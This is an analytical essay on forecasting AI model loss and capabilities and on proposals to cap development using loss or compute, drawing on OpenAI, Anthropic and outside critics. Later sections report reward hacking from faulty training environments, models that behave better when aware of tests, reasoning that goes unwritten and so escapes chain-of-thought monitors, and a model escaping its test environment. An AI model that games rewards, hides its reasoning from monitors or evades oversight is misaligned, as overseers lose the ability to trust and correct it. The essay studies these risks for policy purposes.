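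OpenAI can probably predict the loss of a new model in most cases when the training recipe stays the same, but the main reason to think so is that open projects have succeeded at this. One successful prediction of scores on part of one test is very weak evidence that a developer can predict scores on the next test or for the next model. Even a good record might not last, because some of a team's forecasting skill is unwritten know-how, which can disappear when people leave or the recipe changes.

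## How the claims were received and who relied on them

OpenAI's GPT-4 report drew strong criticism when it came out in March 2023, mostly for how little it disclosed about the model itself. Hardly any of the criticism concerned the forecasts. Researchers and policymakers have since come to rely on the broader idea that compute or loss indicates what a model will be able to do. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using loss to limit AI development.

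### The criticism of March 2023

Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, complained on Twitter that the 98-page paper "proudly declares that they're disclosing *nothing*" about the contents of the training set. His post appears on downes.ca, which reproduces part of The Verge's article on the dispute. Other critics said the secrecy went against OpenAI's founding ethos as a research organisation and made its work harder to replicate, according to a summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. Some added that the secrecy would make it harder to develop safeguards against the threats such models pose.

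Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's reasons for sharing less information, competition and safety, were "self evident". Of its earlier openness, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AI is going to become unbelievably powerful, it makes no sense to open-source it. The blogger Boucher, who quotes the "We were wrong" remark, thought Sutskever had unintentionally made a strong argument against letting a for-profit company control such a technology.

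Interviewers learned little more about how GPT-4 worked. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever spoke of a "recipe for producing magic" and, when asked how OpenAI had made the model less likely to invent facts, replied, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." Jakub Pachocki, then a member of the technical staff, gave slightly more detail, saying the model's larger size and additional training data seemed to be part of the reason. He later became chief scientist and published the company's loss figures.

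None of these critics singled out the forecasts, although the complaint about replication applies to them too. They may have overlooked the forecasting section because its equations and graphs made it look like one of the more open parts of the report.

In one long forum discussion of the report, readers argued about its safety tests, exam scores and release date. A commenter who mentioned the forecasts assumed they had succeeded, and guessed that OpenAI had built on published methods for carrying settings over from small models to large ones, such as the µP method that the Cerebras team tried. A company that carried the settings over incorrectly would fall far short of the expected performance at 10,000 times the compute, so knowing the exact formulas and the negative results could have helped a competitor catch up months or years sooner.

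This defence is more specific than Sutskever's because it identifies what a competitor would gain, but it gives no reason to withhold the dates of the forecasts. Another reader welcomed the secrecy as a way to reduce risk but doubted that most of the details would stay hidden for more than about three months. Some hardware figures did leak, but the small runs and the dated forecasts are still not public.

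### How later writers repeated the claim

Three later works show how differently writers can treat predictable scaling, though three are too few to show which treatment is most common.

Schaeffer and colleagues, whose 2024 paper explains why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict, carefully attribute the claim to OpenAI. Their introduction quotes OpenAI's statements about its predictable methods after the words "OpenAI publicly noted", although "noted" suggests that they accept the statements. They also distinguish loss from capabilities throughout, describing scaling laws for loss as well established and the evidence on specific abilities as less conclusive.

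The 2026 paper on logarithmic-time schedules repeats OpenAI's statement that the forecast was accurate, which its own comparison of exponents didn't depend on.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), a paper on regulation, doesn't distinguish between predicting loss and predicting capabilities. It states as fact that scaling laws "roughly predict the capabilities generated by a given run", and concludes that regulators can approximately predict what kind of advance a new model will be from the resources used to train it. It supports this with three works on scaling laws, including papers by Kaplan and colleagues and by Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted their laws to loss. It doesn't cite the GPT-4 report there, so the belief that capabilities are predictable doesn't rest only on OpenAI's claims.

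The paper's claim goes well beyond what OpenAI reported, which covered only part of one test of abilities. A regulator who assumes that capabilities follow from compute might use compute alone to decide which models need testing, and so miss an ability that appears earlier than expected.

### Compute thresholds

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use compute in this way, with 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for their rules on the largest models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心. A compute threshold is simple, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to get more from the same compute.

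Kaplan thinks this has already happened. According to 机器之心, he argues that better algorithms have made total training compute a much poorer guide to a model's abilities than loss is. He expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run, although it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP.

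### Anthropic's effective compute

Anthropic had earlier tried to account for better algorithms in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing and protecting its models. The policy used a measure called effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations used to train a model for improvements in training efficiency. A model trained with twice the compute and a method twice as efficient would have four times the effective compute. A fourfold increase triggered a full round of tests for dangerous abilities.

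The measure drew attention in 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test on real codebases, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, but Anthropic said the model hadn't reached the fourfold threshold. Some readers asked whether the threshold was too high if a model could improve that much without triggering the tests. They also couldn't tell whether Anthropic had predicted the improvement.

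Outsiders looking for a detailed description of how Anthropic calculated effective compute found none, and they disagreed about what the term meant. It could mean the actual compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, which a developer might estimate by comparing old and new designs, each at its best model size. Or it could mean the compute that a standard series of models would need to reach the same loss. The second meaning requires a scaling law to convert the new model's loss back into compute.

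The choice matters when a developer trains a small model on an unusually large amount of text to make it cheaper to run. Suppose a developer trains the following models with the same methods. The losses come from Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla law.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 |
| B | 23 billion | 12.6 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.97 |
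| C | 210 billion | 4.2 trillion | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.92 |

Model B uses three times as much compute as model A but reaches almost the same loss, because it is too small to make good use of so much text. Suppose B was the last model the developer tested fully. If effective compute means actual compute times an efficiency factor, model C has three times as much as B and needs no new tests. If it means the compute that models with a good balance of size and training text would need to reach the same loss, C has about eight times as much as B and must go through the full tests. So an outsider who knew the size of every model still couldn't tell whether the developer had followed its own policy.

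One reader of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet announcement suggested that, as a safeguard, Anthropic could promise to reconsider its threshold if a model scored at least 10% higher on a test of dangerous capabilities than the company's main measure had predicted. But unless Anthropic also published the predictions, outsiders would have had to trust it to report its own forecasting errors.

In 2026 Anthropic adopted another measure. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it introduced a version of that index when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under the policy. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and tests on a common scale of ability and difficulty. A model doesn't have to take every test, because a good result on a few hard tests is enough to estimate its ability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, as version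 3. Anthropic's use of the index doesn't show whether effective compute still has a role in the policy, since a company could track both.

The index measures a finished model's abilities, so it can show improvements that effective compute might miss. But it doesn't predict those abilities before training, and outsiders can't fully reproduce the scores because Anthropic combines public tests with internal ones.

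### A limit based on loss

Pachocki's essay for OpenAI in November 2026 gives loss a bigger role. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on the next limit and the milestone for crossing it.

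Pachocki chose loss mainly because it has remained informative for years. GPT-2 would fail nearly all modern tests, and GPT-4 had already come close to the top scores on the tests of GPT-2's time, so neither set of tests is useful for comparing GPT-2 with current models. He also thinks that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better text prediction. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning, and therefore before a model learns to act on its own over long tasks. Loss also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research behind the model.

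The last of these advantages matters to Pachocki because he expects AI systems to take over more of that research. He thinks they could conceivably produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He doesn't expect work on alignment and monitoring to keep up, so he wants an agreed stopping point before then. Kaplan shares much of this concern. He wrote for Anthropic that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems building better AI systems without people in control.

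Deciding where the limit should be is much harder. Pachocki singles out the range from 0.68 to 0.70 without knowing which abilities will appear there. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If that's right, developers can set a limit as a precaution, but they can't claim that models on one side of it are safe.

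Such a limit would also make accurate forecasts of loss more important. A developer that had promised not to go below 0.70 would want to know before starting a large run whether it would break that promise. A forecast with an error of 3% could be off by 0.021, about the width of Pachocki's window. The developer could watch the loss and stop early, but by then it would have used much of the compute and be under pressure to finish. Outsiders would therefore benefit from seeing dated forecasts as well as results, because they could then tell whether the developer had knowingly planned a run that would break its promise.

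### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most straightforward is that loss doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. For example, a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's test set would have blocked GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.876, but allowed the more capable o3, whose loss was 0.902. 机器之心 adds that although OpenAI's losses fell faster during 2026, METR found no comparable acceleration in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

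Kaplan's examples are a strong argument against a limit based on loss alone, but a much weaker one against using loss as one of several limits, since Pachocki's proposal allows other measurements.

Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the measure. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. For example, a developer close to the limit could report a worse loss by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, then make up the difference during reinforcement learning. It could also add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text, so that the model predicted the test text less well.

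Developers could do this without intending to deceive anyone, if they simply stopped caring about a number that no customer pays for. Kaplan argues that a limit on measured capabilities would be harder to evade, because a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. But a developer could also do less to bring out a model's abilities in tests than it does for customers, so the results would depend on who ran the tests and how hard they tried.

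Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would make AI less safe by encouraging developers to rely on smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments. A mistake in how an environment awards points can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has linked some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

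To support this argument, Kaplan published results from automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four models that had gone through the same later training. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. It comes from four models made by one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which may be why it behaved better. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which Kaplan expects a limit to change.

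Some evidence points the other way, and Kaplan acknowledges part of it. OpenAI found that as loss falls, its models can complete more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. According to IT之家, Kaplan thinks developers can compensate by making the monitoring models stronger as the monitored models improve. Stronger monitors might catch actions that leave visible traces, such as a model escaping its test environment, but it's less clear that they would reveal a plan the model never writes down.

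Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and tracking several other things alongside it, rather than relying on a single limit. These include scores on a capability index after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees, and a waiting period before developers use a new model to help build the next one.

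His preferred measure would not obviously favour Anthropic. A limit on capability could affect Anthropic first, because by Anthropic's own figures its best released model scored 179.4 on the index, compared with 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is rough because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's only in their public one.

### What outsiders would have to trust

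Under a limit based on loss, the public would have to trust companies about models it has never seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for its released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which put it almost halfway from the released model to 0.70. Anthropic also had an unreleased model ahead of its public ones. A limit that applied only to released models would miss the ones most likely to be speeding up AI research.

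Outsiders would also have to trust that the company had reported every relevant model, kept the test text out of training and measured each base model in the same way. This would require more trust than the GPT-4 forecast did, because OpenAI risked little in 2023 if its forecast was slightly off, while a company that reported a loss below an agreed limit might have to stop a very expensive project.

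A similar problem has arisen with a voluntary delay. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or could confirm the delay. Its writer still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company mentioned a delay in the document it filed before selling shares, where a false statement carries legal risk.

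The same writer makes this criticism of Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Developers who agreed to a limit on loss would face similar questions, such as whether a model trained further on ordinary text counts as a new base model. If they answered those questions themselves, they could comply with the wording of the agreement while outsiders learned very little.

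An evaluator inside the company could check many of these things. But an industry-wide limit would need comparable access at every company, including those that have shown no interest in it. Hindustan Times questions whether rivals will accept a shared limit, especially the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once a model is public, other people can continue training it, and no agreement among the developers would cover them.

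### The case for imperfect figures now

Despite these problems, several people who follow the field closely want companies to publish their losses straight away. thezvi argues that the figures don't need to be comparable between companies at first, because the most useful information is how loss changes from one model to the next within the same company. Errors that affect all of a company's models equally would mostly cancel out when its models are compared.

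Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to base limits on. A colleague, writing in a personal capacity, was less sure it was the right metric for slowing development but considered it much better than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Publication by one company has also encouraged others to publish. Microsoft released a figure within days of OpenAI's essay, and Anthropic released its curve less than two weeks after the essay. Each company might have kept quiet if it had been the only one asked. OpenAI gave safety as its reason for publishing its losses in 2026, although in 2023 it had cited safety as a reason to withhold technical details. The published losses gave METR enough data to detect an apparent acceleration that outsiders could previously only have guessed at.

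There is a stronger case for publishing figures now than for basing binding limits on them. A company has less reason to distort its reported loss before anything depends on it, so figures published now could give later auditors a baseline. For example, an auditor who knew how a company's losses had usually fallen towards the end of training would be more likely to notice if the company changed that stage of training just as it approached a limit. The baseline would be more useful if companies also published their forecasts, because later readers could then see which changes in loss the companies had expected.
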